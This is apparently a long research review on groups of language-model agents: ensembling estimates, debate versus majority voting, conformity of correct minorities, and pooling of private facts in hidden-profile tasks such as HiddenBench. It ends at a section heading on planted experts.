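Diversity helps when members err in different directions. A formula in Page's lecture slides makes this precise for members whose guesses vary by chance:

expected squared error of the average = *B*² + *V*/*n* + [ (*n* − 1)/*n* ] × *C*

Here *B* is the members' average bias, meaning how far their guesses tend to lie above or below the truth. *V* is the average variance of a member's guess, and *C* is the average covariance between two members' guesses, which is positive when they tend to be too high or too low together. Adding members shrinks only the *V*/*n* term. If every member tends to overestimate by 10, the expected squared error stays at 100 or more no matter how many guesses the group averages. If half the members tend to overestimate by 10 and the other half tend to underestimate by 10, *B* is zero.

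### Different models or more samples of one model

Repeated samples of one model share its bias, so the formula suggests that a group should gain more from using different models. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, tested this on images. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 11B estimated the weight of people, the weight of small objects and the price of products on Amazon, with 100 images for each task. On the two weight tasks, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, for a total of 225 answers per image across the three models. Every answer came from a separate call with no shared context.

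The best method took the median of one temperature-0 guess from each model. On average, it was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses, ranging from 65% to 71% across combinations of task and prompt. The median did better than the mean because a single wild guess affects it less. Including answers from higher temperatures cost more and gave no significant improvement. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median came closer than two of the three models could have come by answering repeatedly on their own.

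The 68% figure shows that the group beat the typical guess, which is weak synergy. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the middle of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. Individual models sometimes had a lower error than the group, but no model was best on every task, so the median was useful to someone who didn't know which model to trust. The study used only three models, all now old. In at least one case, extra information mattered more than any way of combining guesses. Adding the product's title to the prompt cut the group's average relative error on prices from 88% to 45%.

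Repeated sampling can still help when a model's own answers vary widely. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran 960 prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across eight estimation tasks. Averaging reduced the error within one model and across models, by up to 37 percentage points. The two studies are compatible if the temperature-0 guesses of Talebirad and colleagues were already close to each model's typical answer, because averaging more samples would then have removed little random variation.

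## Debate when every agent sees the same question

Unlike voters, agents in a debate can correct their answers before the group decides. When every agent has read the whole question, messages contain only other agents' answers and reasoning, so debate helps only if agents use that reasoning well.

### The protocol and its first results

Most studies of debate follow the protocol Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each agent answers alone, then reads the others' solutions and revises its own. All agents revise at the same time, for a fixed number of rounds, and the group's answer is the majority vote on their final answers.

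Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for one agent. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.1% on multiple-choice academic questions and from 66.0% to 73.8% on the facts in short biographies. In some runs, the group reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one, while in others the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently endorsed it.

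These gains over one agent include the effect of the final vote, and even a comparison with a vote can mislead if the software misreads the agents' final answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) showed this in *Debate or Vote* with copies of Qwen2.5 7B on 300 school mathematics problems. With the 2023 method of extracting answers, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older method had marked many correct answers as wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than the debate's.

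### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues explain the strength of voting with a mathematical model of debate. In the model, each agent has a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total, which they call the agent's belief in the answer. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. In each round, the agent reads everyone's latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

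Suppose three agents all start with counts of 3 and 2. The table shows what can happen in one round.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6 and 2 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5 and 3 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4 and 4 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3 and 5 | 0.375 |

Weighting each new belief by how likely it is to arise gives an average of 0.6, the same as before the round. Some debates move the agents toward the right answer and others move them away from it, and the two effects cancel.

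The same happens with any counts. Let *S* be an agent's total count and *p* its belief in the right answer, so that its count for the right answer is *pS*. If it reads *m* answers, each right with probability *p*, it should see *mp* right answers on average. Therefore

expected new belief = (*pS* + *mp*) / (*S* + *m*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

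The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy, which can stay constant while the vote's accuracy changes. In the example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time on the first answers and 64.2% after one round of debate, because the agents have all read the same answers and tend to err together. If the agents start with counts of 2 and 3 instead, the round raises the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%.

The derivation requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail if the agents differ or if each reads only its neighbours in a ring. The model also adds 1 to a count for every answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it, so an agent cannot recognise a better argument. Debate could therefore still help real agents, but any systematic gain has to come from something the model leaves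 out. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another theorem from 2025, which models debate as inference about hidden concepts and gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested the model with groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and judging which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. The table gives average accuracy in percent when every debater read all the others' responses.

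| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote had the highest average for both models, although it used less computation than the debates. Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that benchmark, Qwen's vote averages 73.2% and its debate 73.4%, while Llama's vote still leads by 2.5 points. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within a point of the vote on each of four benchmarks.

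Choi and colleagues also tested the martingale prediction directly. They ran the next round of a debate on formal logic questions five times and compared the agents' average accuracy with their accuracy in the previous round. In six comparisons, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, close to the predicted change of zero.

The fit was less close over whole debates, which sometimes lowered the Qwen agents' accuracy. Between the first and fifth rounds, their average accuracy changed by about a point or less on four benchmarks, but it fell by 4 to 5 points on arithmetic and school mathematics and by 9 on formal logic. On arithmetic, agents averaged 81.4% alone and 54.0% in the first round of debate, so reading other answers apparently lowered accuracy immediately.

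### Twenty-three models against nine independent samples

The models in those experiments are now old, and the vote used fewer answers than the debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters. It compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods generated nine answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 100 problems per task.

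| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote on nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks that left room for improvement, but it showed no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. The vote was 2.3 points better on common sense, and the differences on the other tasks could easily be due to chance. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when the text that agents read is included, and it took 1.6 times as long.

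Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten groups that each mixed different models, a vote on the first answers scored 84.6%. After the agents had read one another's answers once, the vote scored 87.2%, and further rounds up to the fifth added nothing. The neutral model does not predict the gain from the first exchange. But each agent had written two answers by then, and the main comparison suggests that drawing more independent answers would have helped about as much.

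Mixing models did not give debate an advantage over voting either. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 groups of three different models and compared each group's debate with a vote on nine answers from the same models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Some groups of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more, but this happened more often with voting than with debate.

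In the persona condition, each agent received an unusual character to play, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues chose the three personas whose internal representations in the model differed most. These groups did worse than ordinary debaters on every task. Groups with three nearly identical personas did even worse, scoring 4.3 points lower than ordinary debate on school mathematics, 4.2 lower on academic questions and 7.3 lower on common sense, which suggests that extreme diversity was not the cause. Playing any persona seems to have made these models less accurate, though different personas at least led to less similar mistakes. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

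A technical fault initially made debate look worse than it was. The record of a debate grows with every round, and for five models that reason at length it filled the context window, so the agents returned empty answers. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points in one comparison, but the gap closed when Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected cases with a larger window.

The experiments used small models because the strongest ones answer nearly all of the short questions correctly, which would hide any effect of debate. The results are therefore good evidence about small models on short questions, but they don't show how much debate helps the strongest models on problems those models still get wrong.

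### Debate, blackboards and delegation at equal tokens

He and colleagues used harder tasks and other protocols. With groups of Qwen3.5 9B agents, they tested debate, a blackboard system called DeLM, and AOrchestra, in which a manager delegates subtasks. They compared each with a majority vote of solo agents that generated as many tokens, the second level of their equal-budget ladder. The six benchmarks covered graduate-level science, long texts, documents presented as page images, web research, software repair and formal proofs, though not every system ran on all six.

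None of the three beat the vote by a statistically clear margin on any benchmark. On the science questions, debate and the blackboard scored up to 2.2 points above the vote, a difference that could be chance. On web research, debate scored 5.5 to 17.8 points below it, depending on group size.

The largest losses were in software repair, where debate scored 17 points below the baseline, delegation 36 below and the blackboard 51 below. A vote can't combine different repairs to a program, so the baseline there was practically the score of one agent. The blackboard and delegation systems also submitted whatever answer they had recorded when they stopped, so unfinished work may explain part of their losses. These results show that coordination can lower scores, but they aren't evidence that voting is a good way to repair software.

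A larger model didn't change the result on the science questions. Four Qwen3.8 27B agents scored 89.9% with debate and 90.9% with a blackboard, and neither group clearly beat a single agent. A 27B reviewer that chose among the answers of 9B agents did beat the vote, by 3.7 to 13.1 points on the four benchmarks where He and colleagues tried it. But that reviewer was a stronger model than the agents it judged, and a 9B reviewer clearly beat the vote only on web research.

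### How a correct minority gives way

If one agent is right and the others are wrong, a debate gives it a chance to convince them but also exposes it to several copies of the wrong answer. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the agent can change its mind simply because more peers disagree with it. Suppose it has counts of 4 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.8. It answers correctly, but its four peers all give that wrong answer. Adding these five answers to its counts makes them 5 and 5, and its belief drops to 0.5. If everyone repeats their answers, the counts become 6 and 9, and its belief falls to 0.4.

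Many language models behave somewhat like this. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave each agent seven peers and varied how many of them sided with the agent against a wrong answer. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

| Model size | No allies | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
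| 27 billion or more | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

*LLMs Trust Their Own* contrasts its results with human behaviour, where a single ally is enough for a person to resist an otherwise unanimous group. The small and medium models mostly kept following the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority. The large models resisted more from the start, and each ally helped them resist further. Only two of the 12 models were in the smallest group, so its exact rates are uncertain.

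An agent that gives in to its peers may still retain what led it to the right answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that depend on an intermediate fact, such as the city where someone was born when the question asks for the country. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer. In all four models tested, agents that adopted this answer still represented the original intermediate fact in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. This was true even when the agents could no longer see their own earlier answer. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore overstate how many agents the arguments convinced.

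Agents in a debate can abandon enough right answers to cancel most of the benefit of debating. Hu and colleagues compared a two-agent debate with a vote on three separately sampled answers, using 300 MuSiQue questions. The table shows how many of the vote's wrong answers debate corrected and how many of the vote's right answers debate replaced with wrong ones.

| Agreement among the three samples | Llama 8B: corrected | Llama 8B: spoiled | Ministral 8B: corrected | Ministral 8B: spoiled |
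|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 17 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Two the same | 14 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 16 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

Debate brought a net gain only when all three samples differed. Hu and colleagues conclude that debate is safe when disagreement is strong. But the vote was seldom right in these cases, so debate had few right answers to lose. It lost 2 of the 12 right answers from Llama's vote and half of the roughly 18 from Ministral's. Disagreement is therefore a much more reliable sign that the vote is weak than that agents will keep a right answer.

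Choi and colleagues estimated what debate could achieve if agents never abandoned a right answer, using the answer key to lock each agent's answer once it was right. After five rounds, the Qwen groups averaged 82.9%, well above the vote's 76.9%. Users have no answer key, so the researchers also tried making agents keep or copy the majority's answer. This raised the average to about 76%, still slightly below the vote.

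### What has to change for debate to help

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate the gains and losses in a formula:

gain over the vote = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*

*H* is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but some agent is right, and *R* is how often debate leads to the right answer in those cases. *N* is the share on which no agent is right at first, and *I* is how often debate still leads to the right answer. *V* is the share on which the vote is right, and *L* is how often debate then leads to a wrong answer.

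Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, wrong on 15% where at least one agent is right, and wrong on 15% where no agent is right. If debate corrects 40% of the first group of errors and 5% of the second, it adds 6.75 percentage points of accuracy. If it also spoils 10% of the vote's right answers, it loses 7 points, for a net loss of 0.25. Because the vote is usually right, debate can lower accuracy even when it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones.

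Agents could improve this balance by giving more weight to sound reasoning than to unsound reasoning. In the transcripts of Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, whereas the neutral model predicts equal rates. This difference could mean that agents favor sound reasoning, but it would also appear if they simply joined a majority that is usually right, and joining the majority doesn't improve the vote.

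Zhao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reasoning. They took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, removed every stated answer, and showed them to an agent facing the same question and candidate answers. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agent favoured the right answer more after the correct explanation than after the incorrect one, with odds about seven times higher in the weakest case. This shows that agents respond to the content of an explanation as well as to the number of peers behind an answer. It doesn't show that they can tell good reasoning from bad, because an agent that followed every explanation equally would also favour the right answer more after a correct one. A stronger test would measure whether correct explanations move agents further toward the truth than incorrect ones move them away from it.

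The same study offers some evidence that debate can beat a vote on a similar number of answers. Across eight sets of questions, four-agent debate with Qwen3 4B averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote on 20 samples. With OLMo 3 7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Without one set of 60 moral questions, debate's lead with Qwen3 shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Its lead with OLMo doesn't depend on that set, but five of the eight sets had only 60 questions each. With an older model, Qwen2.5 3B, debate did almost no better than the vote, so the benefit may depend on how well a model evaluates what it reads.

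Even if agents couldn't recognize good arguments, debate could also help if accurate agents were harder to sway than inaccurate ones. In the counting model, suppose one agent has counts of 18 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, while two others have 1 and 1. Their average belief in the right answer is 0.633. After one round in which all three read every answer, the expected average is 0.675, because the first agent's large counts keep its belief nearly fixed while the others move toward it. If the first agent's counts were 2 and 18 instead, the average would fall from 0.367 to 0.325.

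*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a related result for agents that weight one another's answers by confidence. If more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. Starting with more diverse answers improves only the initial chance of success. According to a proof in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training may also produce such a rise by making agents better judges of what they read. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns, however, that filtering answers by confidence can make agents even more likely to conform blindly when the confidence scores are unreliable.

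## Pooling facts held by different agents

Communication has more to offer when agents hold different facts, but only if they mention the right ones and their readers use them.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that all members share favour a wrong choice, while their private facts reveal the right one once the group pools them. Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B, and every fact carries the same weight. All four know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of B. Each agent has three facts for A and one for B, so a vote would be unanimous for A. That choice would be wrong, because the group's combined facts favour B by four to three.

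Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used a mock election to test how well groups pool facts held by different members. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and four negative ones, and each rival had four of each. In 18 groups, every student read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each student saw only two of the best candidate's eight positive attributes but all four of his negative ones. The four students still had all the facts between them, but only 18% of these groups chose him.

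Discussion tended to strengthen the initial bias. In one version, which steered all the students toward the same rival, support for that rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Seven groups chose the best candidate even though their facts were split. All seven included at least two students who had preferred him from the start, so these groups may have chosen him without pooling their facts.

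Stasser and Titus explain the failure with two biases. People tend to mention facts that support their current preference, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. The second bias is strong even without the first. If each agent that knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a private fact comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all four agents know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76% of the time. In the example with options A and B, the discussion would contain on average 2.3 of the three facts for A and 1.2 of the four for B.

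Later studies of people support this account. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups discussed far more shared than unshared information and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

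Outside help can improve a group's decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people chose among three job candidates. All three members picked the right candidate in 32.6% of the 46 groups without help and in 56.5% of the 92 groups helped by a language model. The model, which didn't know the answer, summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 2.3 when the model wrote to the whole group and 1.9 when it wrote to members privately. Both versions were equally successful, so better disclosure may not fully explain the improvement.

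The hidden profile is useful for research on language models because it separates communication from other sources of success. No member can reliably succeed alone, so a high group score is unlikely to come from one strong member. The score of a single agent given all the facts is the upper limit, so a group that scores far below it is failing to exchange or use its facts.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. All four are told that West City and East Town have good accommodation and that there has been a mudslide on the trails to North Hill.

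Each leader also has one private fact. One knows the river is just below the bridge, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, the facts about the river and the dam rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel, so the villagers should take the driveway to North Hill.

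Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest. A generated task passed only if GPT-4.1 agents that had not communicated were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed.

Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after a group discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group score, 67.1%, which was 31 points below its score with all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap was 75 points. A model's score with all the facts was therefore a poor predictor of its groups' scores.

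Li and colleagues also gave the three handmade tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes. The table shows how often individual members chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are rough because there were only 24 human groups and three tasks.

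### Failing to disclose and failing to use

A group can fail because its agents don't state their private facts or because they reason poorly about the facts they receive. Li and colleagues separated these causes on 18 of the tasks by changing how the agents communicated. In one condition, every agent had to state everything it knew in its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised what the others had already disclosed. In the third, each agent was asked to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. After two rounds of this, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted.

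| Protocol | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a summarising agent | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Share facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| State everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could solve nearly all the tasks once every agent had shared all its facts, so for these short lists of facts the main problem was that agents didn't share them. Gemini's large gain from summaries suggests that its agents had often mentioned the facts but not used them. The size of these improvements may not carry over to other tasks, because Gemini's ordinary groups started from an unusually low baseline of 17.3%, compared with 55.0% on the full benchmark. The ordinary instructions also told agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from sharing facts.

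Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 19.7 points in groups of six, and only 0.6 points in groups of seven. One likely reason is that the generated tasks give every member a private fact that the group needs. If each fact has an 80% chance of coming up, all of them come up 51% of the time in a group of three and 21% in a group of seven. But groups of different sizes also had different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the decline.

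### Cooperation and contradiction

A group of agents may settle on the shared favourite before the private facts come up if its members agree too readily, and may never settle on anything if they always object. Li and colleagues tested this trade-off on three tasks. GPT-4.1 agents told to be cooperative were right 20% to 24% of the time. Agents told to be very conflictual were right 25.8% of the time, but none of their groups reached a majority for the right option.

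A single dissenter sometimes helped. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to take an adversarial stance, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but it was only 34.2% with two dissenters and 24.2% with three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding one dissenter cut accuracy on these tasks from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent may keep a group from agreeing too early, but it can also disrupt a group that is already exchanging facts well.

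For GPT-4.1, asking directly for information worked about as well as the best level of dissent. Accuracy was 36.7% when agents knew that others might have different facts and 46.7% when they were instructed to share everything they knew. Both were well below the 73.3% that single agents achieved with all the facts. Three tasks are too few to rank the methods precisely.

### A newer model that pools better

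In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test of its own models. In each episode, four agents discussed a decision such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted for one of two options. Over 400 episodes per model, the majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents. In groups of the other models, it did so 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

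The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random, because the shared facts led them to the wrong one. The Mythos 5 result shows that poor pooling is not inherent to language-model groups. It also fits Anthropic's observation that scores on this test rose with the models' general ability. Li and colleagues, however, found no reliable relation of this kind among 15 mostly older models. The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because HiddenBench tasks have at least three options and the benchmark's main score counts individual agents rather than majorities.

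To succeed, an agent has to recognise that its private fact matters, and the others have to believe it despite an apparent consensus. Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting would help with this but also make them easier to deceive. In a separate experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate was raised, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 was therefore good at both using unshared facts and resisting a liar in these tests, although the experiments measured the two abilities separately.

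### Facts or conclusions

An agent that speaks up can share its facts or the conclusion it drew from them. In the example with options A and B, each agent concludes from its own facts that A is better. If all four post their conclusions, every reader sees unanimous support for A, but if they post their private facts, every reader can count four facts for B and three for A.

He and colleagues used HiddenBench to compare several ways of communicating in groups of four Qwen3.8 27B agents. The table also gives pass@*n* for solo agents that each had the shared facts and one member's private facts.

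| Protocol | Group accuracy | Pass@*n* at the same budget | Budget in solo agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard | 36.9% | 70.0% | 8.6 |
| Two-round debate | 68.8% | 70.3% | 8.8 |
| Three-round debate with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 73.2% | 11.1 |
| All facts attached to the record, with free comments | 88.1% | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Fact forwarding | 95.9% | 64.9% | 6.2 |

Under fact forwarding, members could pass on only their own private facts, word for word. This protocol was the most accurate of these and used the fewest resources. Debaters and blackboard members could write what they liked, and they often sent conclusions based on only some of the facts. Members who read these conclusions adopted them without receiving the facts they lacked.

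Arguments can mislead even an agent that has all the facts. The protocol that attached all the facts gave every member access to them, but the group scored 7.8 points lower than with forwarding, and in one run a comment misled an agent that held them all. Attaching the facts apparently did no harm in itself, because a protocol that combined it with forwarding scored 97.2%.

Smaller models gained more from forwarding. Compared with a two-round debate that included the hint, forwarding raised accuracy by 17.7 points for the 27B model and by 55 points for Qwen3.5 9B. But the experiment made forwarding unusually easy, because the software had a complete list of the facts and rejected any forwarded line that was not on it. In ordinary work, an agent would have to separate the relevant facts in a long document from interpretation on its own.

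### Hubs and the cost of organising

Forwarding every fact to everyone may be impossible when agents can read only a little. In a study by He and colleagues, each of four agents could read only one message but could give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every private fact. That agent became a hub, working out the answer and sending its analysis to the others.

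Groups with transfers scored 67.7%, compared with 49.6% for groups without them. A round of planning before any reading raised the score further, to 82.2%. The agents formed hubs without being told to, but the rules encouraged it because only an agent with every private fact could post an analysis. Of the six models that He and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.8 27B formed hubs regularly. One other, gpt-oss-120b, did so in 4.5% of runs, and the remaining four never did.

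Negotiating the arrangement took many tokens. The self-organising groups generated 21 times as many tokens as a solo agent, while groups with a hub chosen by the researchers generated 11 times as many and scored 86.3%. On a subset of 56 tasks, self-organising groups with a planning round spent about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, including a quarter on waiting. He and colleagues also had the model write instructions for its own group before it started, using only the rules of the task. The instructions described the same kind of hub, and groups that followed them scored 87.9% with about nine times as many tokens as a solo agent.

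Agents had similar trouble dividing up their reading in DocSweep, the test with facts scattered across many documents. The group with assigned readers scored 93.0%, but agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents and scored 20.0%, barely above pass@*n*. Agents given instructions the model had written in advance scored 86.1%. The model could therefore design and follow a good division of labour, but its copies could not reliably negotiate one while working.

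### Training groups on their own messages

He and colleagues also tried to improve groups by training them on messages from their own discussions, without giving them correct answers. A 27B model wrote 1,500 hidden-profile tasks, and the researchers kept the 697 that agents could solve only by pooling facts, using 501 for training and 196 for testing. An automatic check selected opening messages in which an agent stated all its private facts and took no position on the answer. The researchers trained the model on these messages to produce a first generation. They then trained a second generation on messages from the first, preferring the shortest message that passed the check.

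The table shows each group's accuracy minus the pass@*n* of untrained agents at the same budget, in percentage points. The 4B groups used a longer form of debate than the others, so their absolute levels are not comparable with those of the other groups.

| Model | Untrained | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | −49.8 | −7.7 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −25.3 | −2.8 | +15.9 |
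| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.9 | +20.1 | +28.4 |

For the 27B model, the second step came from a drop in budget from 9.6 solo agents to 6.4, while accuracy stayed the same.

To check whether any extra training would have produced the same gains, He and colleagues trained a control with the second generation's recipe but used messages from the untrained model. The 9B control scored 19.2 points below the second generation, and the average gap across four further training seeds was 11.5 points. Learning from an already improved group therefore contributed to the gains.

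They also tested whether the agents had simply become better at solving the tasks. In a 9B run with the longer debate, a single agent with all the facts scored 92.7% before the first round of training and 92.6% after it. On tasks that a single agent could solve both before and after that round, the group's accuracy rose by 17.7 points, so the agents had evidently learned to exchange facts better. The researchers' check had helped them learn this by selecting messages that stated facts and left out opinions.

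The gains continued over more generations on another set of hidden-profile tasks. Each new version of a 9B model replaced the previous one only if it did better on fresh tasks. Five of eight attempts succeeded, and group accuracy rose from 50.9% to 88.6%. In a control for a related run, each agent trained on its own solo work under the same limits. Four agents trained this way improved but stayed far below the group trained on its discussions. The accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same 200 tasks to choose among candidate versions. They also graded answers against the consensus the untrained model reached when it had all the facts, not against an independent answer key.

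Gains on two other tests are harder to attribute to better pooling. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, the average score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25 over six generations. A control that kept training on games from one fixed generation reached about 2.9. On PlanBench, where agents plan how to rearrange blocks, group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 95.0%. But every agent saw the whole problem, and the accuracy of a single agent's final plan also rose, from 42.3% to 77.3%. The results don't show how much of the improvement required a group, because no control trained agents separately.

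When researchers can't check individual messages, they can train on the group's final result, but they must decide how to divide the credit among the agents. He and colleagues had groups of four 4B agents search software documentation for contradictory passages. Before training, 33.3% of the contradictions the group reported were real. Rewarding agents for their own success cut this to 12.2%, and giving every agent the team's score cut it to 15.3%, because agents reported many more doubtful pairs of passages. A third rule split the credit for a discovery among the agents that reported it and penalized each false report's author. This raised the share of reported contradictions that were real to 58.4%, though the group still found only 9.2% of the contradictions in the documentation, up from 6.2%.

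### How closely these tests resemble real work

Splitting the facts between agents guarantees a role for communication, so these experiments are weak evidence that groups are better than single agents. One agent with all the facts did almost as well as the forwarding group, so a developer who can give one agent all the facts has little reason to split them. The experiments are more useful for measuring how well agents pool facts that are already separate.

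A hidden profile is artificial mainly in which facts it keeps private, and less in splitting facts among members. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven facts for the better option and four for the worse one, distributed among three people. If each person knows three of the facts for the better option and two for the worse, all three already prefer the better option and can vote for it without discussion. If everyone knows all four facts for the worse option but only three of the seven for the better one, all three prefer the worse option. Researchers deliberately chose tasks of the second kind for the language-model tests. The groups' low scores therefore show that groups can fail when shared information is misleading, not how often they will fail in ordinary use.

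Facts can stay separate because no one is allowed to combine them. Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission, which found that different US agencies had held clues to the attacks, but a culture of restricting information kept any of them from putting the clues together. AI agents that work for different organisations could face similar restrictions. Li and colleagues give the example of a system failure in which one agent monitors network logs, another hardware sensors and a third software errors. The material may also be too large for one agent's context, as in the collections of data files that Salemi and colleagues divided among helper agents.

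These settings add difficulties that HiddenBench mostly leaves out. An agent with thousands of lines of logs cannot put all its information in its first message, and some of that information may be false or confidential. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a setting closer to this kind of work. All agents receive some of the same search results, and each also has documents that only it found. In each round, every agent writes a private answer, publishes an answer to the group, and may share one of its documents. Researchers can then tell whether an agent kept a useful document to itself, or shared its evidence but hid its disagreement.

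## Recognising and following the best member

When one member of a group knows much more than the others, the group can do well just by adopting that member's answer. To do this, the others have to recognise the best member and then give up their own views. Pappu, El and colleagues tested both steps and concluded that teams of language models fail mainly at the second. Their experiments with survival exercises support this, but their benchmark results fit it less well.

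### Three exercises with a planted expert

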